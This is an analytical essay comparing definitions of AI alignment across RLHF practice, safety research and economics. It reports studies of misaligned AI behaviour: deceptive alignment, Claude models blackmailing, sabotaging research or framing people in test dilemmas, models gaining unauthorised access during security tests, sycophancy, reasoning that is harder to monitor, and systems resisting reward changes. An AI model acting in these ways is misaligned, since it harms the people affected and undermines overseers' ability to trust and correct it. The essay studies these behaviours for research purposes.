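The three headings in the instructions came from Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, define an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words for being simple and memorable, and because the words seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls this one of the most prominent and influential frameworks for AI assistants.

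An appendix defines alignment more abstractly, as how much two agents' rankings of outcomes overlap. Askell and colleagues then list questions this leaves open, including whether the ranking should reflect preferences or wellbeing, which people the AI should be aligned with, and how to combine the rankings of people who disagree. They also considered a fourth "h", "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them. They thought it a good candidate but left it out, and the list spread without it. OpenAI later added a similar quality, responsiveness to oversight, to its definition.

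Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. For example, instructions for building a bomb would help the person who asked for them but could endanger others. Bai and colleagues measured this conflict by training reward models on helpfulness data alone or harmlessness data alone. Each model did much worse than chance at predicting people's choices on the other quality. Training on both kinds of data worked better, but someone had to choose the proportions.

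Bai and colleagues let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, apart from telling them that lying isn't helpful. The raters were mostly workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and at one stage about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data. The raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. They could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

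### Written principles and feedback from AI

In 2022 people still did most of the rating. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaced human judgements about harm with a language model's, but still used human ratings to train for helpfulness.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes the procedure step by step. First, a model trained only to be helpful responds to prompts that people designed to draw out harmful replies. It then criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become training examples. In the next stage, the trained model produces pairs of answers. A feedback model receives each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle picked at random from a list called the constitution. Its probabilities for the two options become the training label, and the remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

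When a model supplies the labels, a label of 0.6 for answer A goes into the same formulas as a 60% majority of raters. But it means that the model gave A a 60% probability under one principle, and there may be no group of people who split 60 to 40. In exchange, outsiders can read the standard. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that people's main job is now to choose the principles, whereas before they had to supply tens of thousands of labels.

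Those principles have also changed. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes Anthropic's first constitution for its model Claude as a static collection of material from authoritative sources, which researchers used to direct an AI judge. The current constitution gives Claude arguments for every value and rule, and favours good judgement over rigid rules. Its main author is Amanda Askell, first author of the 2021 definition.

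*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is free for anyone to reuse, into a reward function. It uses a Claude model to translate the text into 329 items, each with a scoring scale and grading instructions. It then uses AI feedback to set the items' initial weights, which determine what happens when honesty conflicts with kindness. An engineer can inspect and change each weight, which is hard to do with a reward model fitted to thousands of unexplained choices.

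Principles can also come from ratings. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes methods from 2025 that infer written principles that would explain people's choices. These principles could help developers find out what their raters had been rewarding.

Experience has also weakened the idea that good behaviour in the tested cases is enough. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that an intervention had reduced misbehaviour on its target test but had not improved results in separate automated audits. Anthropic called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training Claude on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs carried over better to new situations, as did teaching it to explain why some actions were better than others. Researchers still judged success by behaviour,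 but they no longer assumed that examples of good behaviour were the best way to teach it.

### What the method assumes

RLHF in effect treats a model as a set of outputs. The reward model scores texts, so a good answer gets the same score whether the model wrote it for a good reason or a bad one. The method therefore cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only while people are watching.

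The principal is an unnamed average of several groups' preferences. It combines the raters' choices with the developer's instructions, screening test and settings, and customers influence it through the prompts they send. The resulting preferences may not be those of any actual person. If the raters' choices settle one kind of question and the company's rules settle another, the trained model may serve a combination that neither the raters nor the company would have chosen.

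This approach represents a value as a choice between two texts. That works well for clear writing, which people recognise easily, but less well for fairness between groups, since one conversation may look fair when thousands of them together are not. Philosophers use the term "preferentism" for the view that preferences adequately represent values, and Jha and colleagues cite critics who want standards negotiated among everyone with a stake in the system. STS scholars add that ratings of text leave out the organisations through which a model affects people.

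### An empty signifier

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argue that "alignment" can attract wide support because it has no agreed content. They call it an "empty signifier", a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau that Varshney also uses. Different groups can give such a word their own meaning, as politicians do with "justice" in election speeches. In Laclau's theory, such a word also helps groups exercise power, because they can present their particular aims as everybody's.

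Kirk and colleagues point out that "aligned" has to be given some meaning once training starts. Somebody has to write guidelines, hire raters and collect data, and "the question of 'which' becomes a question of 'whose'". They ask dataset designers to report whether the ratings concern something broad, such as which answer is better, or specific qualities, such as honesty. They also ask designers to report whether they prescribe what these words mean or let raters interpret them, an approach they call descriptive.

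| | Descriptive | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | A website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots | A project that asks which summary is best, and explains in detail what makes a summary good |
| Specific | Bai and colleagues' ratings of helpfulness and harm | A web-searching model whose raters receive a video and detailed instructions on helpfulness |

These decisions affect how to interpret disagreement among raters. If designers want to enforce one definition, a rater who departs from it has probably misunderstood the guidelines, but if they want to learn how people's views vary, the disagreement is the information they need. Bai and colleagues invited raters to use their own interpretations and then fitted a single score to the results, which suits neither purpose very well. Kirk and colleagues also criticise widely used datasets of this kind for ignoring who the raters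 are, which matters most when the raters supply the definitions.

Kirk and colleagues deliberately do not say which box in their framework is best. They want developers to report their position so that others can criticise it. They accept that people disagree less about extremes, such as whether a model should try to kill someone, than about marginal cases.

The many conflicting definitions they quote show that researchers lack a shared one. Their claim that this vagueness helps powerful groups needs more evidence, such as a case where a company gained from leaving the term undefined. Their closest evidence is that a few crowdworkers in the United States have set standards for models that people use all over the world. That imbalance is real, but a wish to save money would explain it as well as a struggle for power does.

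### The case for a measurable target

Engineers can reply that an imperfect target does more good than a perfect one they cannot measure. Askell and colleagues argued that anyone able to work on a problem directly should do so unless they have a good reason not to. They thought that suitable models now existed, and that repeated failure to make one helpful, honest and harmless would at least reveal the hardest parts of the problem. Ouyang and colleagues similarly valued the feedback from working with real systems, but admitted that this approach does not directly address problems that arise only with machines more capable than people.

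InstructGPT's improvements over GPT-3 give this reply some support, because a debate about the meaning of "human values" would not have produced them. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where answers should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

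The figure for invented information is the most convincing of these, because a rater can check an answer against the supplied text. Approval is less reliable when raters cannot make such checks. Bai and colleagues found that raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. Their reward model also scored a confident but inaccurate account of American elections much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. In such cases a model can become more aligned by this measure while getting worse at something its developers wanted. The engineers' argument justifies having a target, but not keeping the same one once people have found where it fails.

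### Training that allows for disagreement

Pluralistic methods try to keep the information that a single score loses, and they have better data than the early projects did. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people in 75 countries, which found that participants' preferences about models were subjective and depended on context. It also cites work showing that a model's behaviour changes with the mix of raters and with how researchers handle disagreements among them.

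The choice of method matters even in the simplest case. Suppose 60% of people always want answer A, 40% always want B, both groups care equally, and there is no penalty for drift. Maximising average satisfaction gives A every time. A method that matches the population's preferences gives A 60% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to maximise the satisfaction of the worst-served group, would give each answer half the time. Personalisation would try to identify each user's group and give the answer that group wants. Distributional reward models replace the single score with a range of possible scores, so a developer can see where people are divided before choosing a rule.

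Ratings cannot decide between these rules, because the rules differ over what people owe one another when they disagree. Personalisation looks best for dinner recipes, but much worse if a user wants a model to confirm a false belief about vaccines or if the answer affects someone outside the conversation. *Hidden Consensus* adds that a method can account for diversity and still select a single target when several answers would have been acceptable.

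The methods also assume that raters had preferences to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters may have no settled view and make one up when asked, or may respond to how the question is worded. If half the raters chose at random, a model meant to capture diverse preferences would reproduce their guesses. Researchers could look for this by giving the same person the same comparison twice, to distinguish stable disagreement between people from individuals changing their answers.

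Even a good method for combining preferences can fail in conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that RLHF encourages models to agree with whoever is talking to them, and reports signs of this in two leading models under pressure from users. A developer might train a model to present several views on a disputed question, but the model might drop all but the user's own when the user objects. Each user would then hear mostly their own opinion, even though the model still expressed a wide range of opinions across all users.

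## Alignment in AI safety research as what a system is trying to do

Many AI safety researchers think that ratings of a model's output miss its most important property, its goals. Jha and colleagues set out the argument that if a system is much smarter than people and its objective conflicts with theirs, it has an incentive to hide that objective until nobody can interfere. Researchers call this "deceptive alignment", and such a system could get excellent ratings until it stopped cooperating. On this second definition, "aligned" describes what a system is trying to do, and its behaviour is only evidence of that.

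### Christiano's definition

In the standard definition, from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what ...". Christiano compares A to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not realise that H would mind it, and still be aligned, because "aligned" describes the assistant's motives, not their knowledge or ability. Learning more about H makes the assistant more useful but no more aligned. An aligned AI could build an unaligned one by mistake.

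Suppose an assistant, A, thinks H likes apples and goes to buy some, when H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of "A is trying to do what H wants". On the *de dicto* reading, A aims at whatever H wants and has a false belief about what that is. On the *de re* reading, A would have to aim at what H actually wants, which is oranges. Christiano intends the first, so the assistant buying apples is aligned. An aligned assistant also decides whether to ask about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be, though it can get that decision wrong too.

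| | H gets oranges | H does not get oranges |
|---|---|---|
| A is trying to do what H wants | Aligned | Aligned, but mistaken about H's taste |
| A is trying to get hold of H's bank card | Misaligned, and H is pleased for now | Misaligned, and H may notice |

Ratings would distinguish the columns of this table, while Christiano's definition distinguishes the rows. Jha and colleagues describe an engineering usage in which a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. A model that invents a legal citation while trying to help is misaligned by that standard but not by Christiano's.

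Christiano drew the line here because he thought the problems he left out, such as working out what people really want, were much less urgent and probably needed quite different techniques. This is a good reason for giving the narrower problem a name, and he claimed little more than that, since he had no strong view on whether the name should be "alignment". The problems he left out still matter, because a system that is trying to help a hospital's patients can harm them if it is wrong about the dose.

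The definition also does not specify why A is trying to do what H wants. A contractor may try for the fee and a friend because they share H's aims, but only the friend is likely to keep trying if H can no longer pay.

Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise". He found it unclear how ideas such as intention and motive apply to an AI, and thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic.

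### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's assistance model expresses "what H wants" mathematically. *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces the model from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, to the "assistance games" that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In an assistance game, the machine's task is to serve a person's utility function without knowing what it is. The machine keeps track of its uncertainty about the function and reduces that uncertainty by interacting with the person, so it can treat an objection or an order to stop as information about what the person wants.

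A small example shows why such a machine would accept correction. A household robot is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would be glad (+10) and a 40% chance that the papers matter (−10). Doing nothing is worth 0. Throwing them out at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot announces its plan and waits, the owner will stop it in exactly the bad cases, so waiting is worth

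0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore expects to do better when its owner can stop it. If it were certain that the owner wanted the papers gone, it would expect 10 either way and gain nothing by waiting. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls below 2 once *e* is above 0.4. So the robot's willingness to defer depends on whether it is still uncertain about what the owner wants and whether it thinks the owner is usually right.

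The calculation uses much the same quantities as the one Christiano's assistant makes when deciding whether to ask about fruit, but it leaves out the annoyance of being asked, which would reduce the value of waiting. A system trained with RLHF, by contrast, does not have to represent any doubt about the scores it learned to raise.

*The Specification Trap* accepts that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but objects that they assume the person has a utility function and leave the machine unsure only about which one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values cannot be measured against each other. If so, someone torn between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may have no ranking for a machine to discover, and further questions might push them into adopting one. The objection matters little for decisions about old papers, where people usually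 know what they want once asked, but much more for the large decisions that researchers hope to entrust to advanced systems.

The definition and the example each involve only one person to please. Christiano later restated his definition with "we" in place of H in an interview for AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. His typical bad case was an AI working at cross purposes to humanity, wanting paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Moving from one operator to all of humanity causes no problem in that example, because hardly anyone wants a world full of paperclips.

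Inside a company, whether a model counts as aligned can depend on who H, the principal, is. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies of unwanted behaviour by several developers' models, including "assisting fraud" and "coaching whistleblowers". If H is a dishonest manager, a model that helps with the fraud is trying to do what H wants, and a model that coaches the whistleblower is not. If H is the public, the verdicts may well be reversed. Anyone who counts both as failures needs a further standard, such as a developer's rules on what a model may do on its own initiative.

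### Outer and inner alignment

Christiano thought it was a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people have an incentive to maximise it.

Safety researchers ask whether the training objective captures what people want (*outer alignment*) and whether the system came to pursue that objective (*inner alignment*).

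Developers might train a program to guide a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. If they give it a point for every second the mouse spends near the cheese, the program may learn to keep the mouse circling the cheese without eating it. This is an outer failure, because the program does exactly what earns points. The developers then change the rule so that only eating the cheese earns a point, but in every training maze the cheese is in the top right corner. A program that has learned to find cheese now scores the same as one that has learned to reach that corner. When someone moves the cheese, the second program still steers the mouse skillfully through the maze, but to the wrong place, which is an inner failure. A program that lost its skill would be less worrying, because it would not reach any goal.

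The remedies also differ, since a better reward fixes the circling, while the corner problem calls for more varied mazes or a way of looking inside the program. The failures can also cancel out, because the value of inner alignment depends on the training objective. If the betting firm's chatbot learned to be candid and told customers their odds, it would have failed to adopt its training objective, but the customers would be better off.

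The distinction is harder to apply to language models because each stage of their training has a different objective. There may be no single objective that a model could have adopted or failed to adopt.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, wants developers to control an advanced system's motivations well enough to prevent rogue behaviour even where it could succeed. He calls such situations "dangerous inputs", and his plan begins with making sure that the system follows instructions on safe ones. Developers can hardly test a system by giving it a real chance to seize control, so they have to work from safe cases. Their confidence depends on whether what the system learns on safe inputs carries over to very different, dangerous ones.

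### Does good behaviour carry over?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. He compares what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection with what an average person would want, and calls it a close contest. This comparison makes sense only if the model has wants that would survive reflection.

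*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how far training carries over. The researchers placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training.

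| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of those | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to *users* who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

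In the second and third rows, the AI in the examples always behaves well, so the gain came mostly from how it explains itself. To get those explanations, the researchers added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to defer to people on final decisions. They deleted the instructions before training the model on the answers.

The last row is the best evidence that the model learned something general. In those conversations a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model has to act, so it could not have passed by copying a refusal from a similar scene. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. The model trained on advice also scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment,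 ahead of models trained on the imitation dilemmas.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although nobody had written the stories with blackmail in mind. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that training can shape broad tendencies, but they fit less well with the idea of a model that has one settled goal. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail: their safety training had accidentally rewarded it, other training had generalized badly, or the safety training had not covered such situations. They largely favor the third, because most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversation, without the software tools that the model could use in the dilemmas. They think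 the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do. In the sabotage test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

The program in the mouse example consistently headed for the corner, so the example does not fit a system whose goal varies with a character's name.

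Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models from one company, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a gloomier assessment from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update explains the team's choice of research and does not report a controlled experiment, so it gives no percentage to compare with those in the table. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training and found that the most obvious kind generalised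 poorly, so their best results may be the exceptions to what Lindsey describes.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for familiar problems. AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But going from one test for deception to another is a much smaller step than going from giving advice to resisting blackmail, or from safe inputs to dangerous ones.

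Lindsey also says it is getting harder to find out what models are trying to do. Researchers have relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

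Christiano's definition is easier to reconcile with this evidence than a theory of fixed goals is, because it allows that A may be trying to do what H wants in one conversation and not in the next. But then "aligned" describes a model in a particular setting, and a developer who calls the model itself aligned is predicting that it will also be aligned in settings nobody has tried.

### Is talk of goals a projection?

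Some researchers doubt that models are trying to do anything. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of "scheming" AI with research on language in apes, and objects to claims that models "understand that they are scheming" or intentionally pursue their goals. In one study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The models answered better than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". But a model that can sort transcripts when asked may not keep track of whether it is being tested when it isn't asked.

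*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) proposes that in such cases researchers should say whether their evidence concerns behaviour, function or causal mechanisms inside the model, and use the language of intent only if they have evidence of causal mechanisms. They should also list other explanations, such as the model being confused, following instructions or playing a role. This is useful because it would have led researchers to the explanation that Kutasov and colleagues reached, that the model was continuing a story.

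People can ascribe goals to animals more easily than to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that an observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions and likely desires. If a hungry dog heads for the kitchen when its owner leaves, it probably believes there is unguarded food there. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations of the two could explain the same action. It is also hard to separate what a model does from what it says in conversation. A model that writes about wanting to avoid shutdown might be reporting a goal, using the statement as a tactic or writing fiction.

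The usual reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives his example of a chess program, whose next move is easier to predict by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that sometimes deceive one another, defends its vocabulary in the same way, on the grounds that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than someone who doesn't. The study makes no claim about mental states, and acknowledges that an agent's written reasoning fluctuates so much that it is often hard to tell whether the agent acted intentionally.

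*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it is optimising for that goal predicts its decisions well. Suppose a mouse comes to ten junctions and turns towards the cheese at nine of them. The hypothesis that it turns towards the cheese 90% of the time gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. The hypothesis that it turns at random gives 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The sequence is therefore about 40 times more probable under the cheese hypothesis.

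Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal and the world. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, random wandering reaches the black hole as well as any other route, and a careless definition would count the mouse as seeking it. It seems a better definition could fix this, but their worry about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the ten turns fit all of these. They conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system.

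A goal that fits a system's behaviour well may be all a forecaster needs, but only if the forecasts are about new situations. "Wants cheese" and "wants the top right corner" predict the same turns until someone moves the cheese. The forecasts in *Trilemma* concern the rest of the same run, which is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, researchers would name a model's goal, write down what the model should do in several altered situations, and see whether their predictions beat those extrapolated from past behaviour alone. To pass, anyone who had inferred a goal from Claude Sonnet 4's conduct in the sabotage test would have had to predict that changing the AI's name would make a difference.

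Companies already use such descriptions to explain real events. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to computer systems during security tests for which their usual safeguards had been switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. If the second description is right, models should also take harmful actions in narrow tasks unrelated to hacking, which developers can check. It is less clear how Christiano's definition applies. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish its assigned task may well be trying to do what its operator asked, but whether it is trying to do what the operator *wants* depends on limits the operator may never have stated.

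## Alignment in economics as a problem of delegation

People who hand over a task rarely state every limit on how to carry it out. Economists study the resulting trouble as the *principal-agent problem*. *User-Agent Value Alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) applied it to machines twelve years before AI safety researchers settled on the word "alignment". The paper describes the problem as "delegation in the absence of trust", in which a principal has to motivate an agent with different values. Here the principal is a user and the agent is a device that can perceive and do only a few things.

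Users and machines also represent the world in different terms. A passenger cares about arriving safely, while a car's program may register only speeds and distances. Shapiro and Gervasio (2003), in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, explain how value alignment could overcome this difference. *Structural* alignment holds when the machine can affect the user's utility only through features that its reward function also covers. Designers can then achieve *functional* alignment, in which the machine always chooses the action the user prefers, by giving each situation the machine can perceive a reward equal to the utility the user would expect from it. Shapiro had proved in 2001 that this is always possible, because the features can, if necessary, include everything the machine observes and does. But the user might then have to assess an enormous number of situations.

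Shapiro's experiments on a simulated freeway show what can go wrong when a reward leaves out a feature. The same driving program learned from four reward functions. The "goldfish driver", named for the fishbowl it might be carrying, lost reward whenever it changed speed or lane. It rarely cut in front of other cars, but it had the shortest following distance of the four, probably because a driver that avoids braking creeps up on slower traffic. Its reward did not include following distance, so a passenger who dislikes tailgating would not have structural alignment with this car.

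### What the principal cannot see or write down

In the standard economic model, the agent is a person with aims of their own. Suppose the owner of an orchard hires a manager. If she works hard, the crop is worth 100, but the effort costs her the equivalent of 20. If she takes it easy, the crop is worth 60. Both could gain from her hard work, because it adds 40 to the crop's value, more than the 20 it costs her. But if she gets a fixed wage and the owner cannot see what she does, she has no financial reason to make the effort. The owner cannot tell much from a poor harvest either, because bad weather may have caused it. Economists call this problem *hidden action*, or moral hazard.

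*Hidden information*, or adverse selection, arises when the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, such as how good the agent is at the job. LaCroix adds the problem of non-verifiability. The owner may know that the manager neglected the trees but be unable to prove it to a court.

Sometimes the principal can solve the problem by selling the business to the agent. If the manager buys the year's crop in advance for 70, hard work leaves her with 100 − 70 − 20 = 10, while taking it easy leaves her with 60 − 70 = −10. So she works hard, and the owner gets 70. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that this works only if the agent has the money and does not mind the risk. Otherwise, the principal usually has to give up part of the profit to motivate the agent, and the two produce less than they could.

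The ideal solution would be a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are far less complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

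### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a reward function is like a contract, and that the two fail for similar reasons.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs money | Better reward design costs money |
| A court could not check some terms | No known method can train a system on some rewards |
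| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| One party conceals information to gain an advantage | An advanced system might conceal information to keep its current reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". By this standard almost every system is misaligned, and they accept that errors in the reward are largely unavoidable. Economists accept that contracts will be incomplete and look for the best incomplete one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to approach rewards the same way.

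Aligning incentives can mean rewarding a measurable task less. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary can be better in such cases. Similarly, engineers can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but not for letting other drivers merge, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall. This qualifies the engineers' case for measurable targets, because pursuing one can damage something valuable that nobody is measuring.

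Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow their main example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not include vases. A person with a contract that pays by the box would walk around the vase, because law and culture add a term to her contract that neither party wrote down. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty.

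Giving the robot a rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a particular situation and count that against an action. This differs from learning one person's preferences, because norms emerge from how members of a group respond to one another.

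Their proposal explains how a worker can act sensibly on a short instruction, which a theory based only on the instruction cannot do. But it makes the community's norms part of the alignment target whether or not they are good. In a town that practised racial segregation, a system that learned the local norms accurately would have learned to enforce segregation.

Employees arrive with their own goals, whereas designers choose an AI's goals, which weakens the comparison with contracts because there seems to be no conflict of interest for a contract to resolve. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict appears as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want, since the system then does well by its reward at their expense. They call such a system "weakly strategic", though the term seems too strong for a box-carrying robot that need not represent the person at all. The comparison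 is closer for "strongly strategic" systems, which might resist a change to their rewards. An employee can demand payment before agreeing to a new contract, and people might similarly have to offer a powerful system something before it accepts new rewards.

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) narrows the difference between human and machine agents by noting that principals sometimes change what people want. Parents try to instil goals in their children, and military leaders try to inspire their soldiers. Programmers, meanwhile, often have to work around old software they cannot rewrite, much as employers use bonuses to work around a dislike of effort. Incentives and goal design are both ways to influence action, and the best choice depends on how far the principal can change the agent.

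### The cost of an incomplete reward

A small example shows how much harm a missing term can do. Suppose the owner of a website has ten units of space to divide between popular videos, x, and local news, y, so that x + y = 10. Her utility is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much utility as going from 5 to 10. She gives an AI system a reward that depends only on x.

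| Videos (x) | News (y) | Reward | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

If the site starts with 2 units of video, the owner's utility and the system's reward rise together until the split is even, so the reward would seem like a good one at first. After that, every increase in the reward makes her worse off. Going from 9 units of video to 9.99 increases the reward by only 11%, but it reduces her utility by more than it rose between 2 units and the even split. As y approaches zero, her utility falls without limit.

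Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only J of them, with J < L. The person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute, as does the reward with every attribute it covers. Resources are limited, so the system can't increase everything forever, and it keeps going until it has pushed its reward as high as possible. Pick any level of utility, however low. The system will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it under two conditions:

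- For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough.

The website example fits the theorem if the attributes are ln x and ln y, since ln y can fall without limit even though y cannot fall below zero. It also shows why the conditions matter. If a law required at least 4 units of news, the system would stop at 6 units of video, and the owner's utility would be 3.18, higher than at the start, even though her reward function would still be incomplete. If her utility were x + y, the first condition would fail, and the missing term would do no harm because her utility would be 10 however the system divided the space.

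Russell warned in 2014 that a system may push the variables missing from its objective to extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify when this is certain to be disastrous in their model. The danger is greatest when the reward leaves out something that people value more as it becomes scarcer and that can fall without limit.

They also examine what the person can do. One option is to prevent the system from changing any attribute that the reward leaves out, which is hard if nobody can list them all. Another is to keep revising the reward. For example, at 2 units of video and 8 of news, a little more video adds utility at a rate of 1/2 per unit, while losing news subtracts 1/8 per unit, so she should reward video. At 5 units of each, both rates are 1/5, and she should stop. Revising the reward works if the system changes things slowly enough for her to react and does not waste resources.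 If it might destroy a great deal of news for a tiny gain in video, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. The economic model therefore supports Soares and Fallenstein's demand that people be able to correct a system, without assuming that the system would resist correction.

### Direct and social alignment

The website's owner minded losing the local news. If her readers had minded and she had not, she would have had no complaint about a system that removed it. Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from *social alignment*, in which its goals take into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

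In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, this is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns about the polarisation and carries on, the system has done what he wanted and the failure is one of social alignment. The model may be identical in both cases. Better engineering could help Mark if he is dismayed, but if he is content to carry on, he has no reason to use it, and people outside the company would need laws, social norms or market pressure. Whether he changes the model is better evidence of which case it is than whether he says he is dismayed, since anyone can say that.

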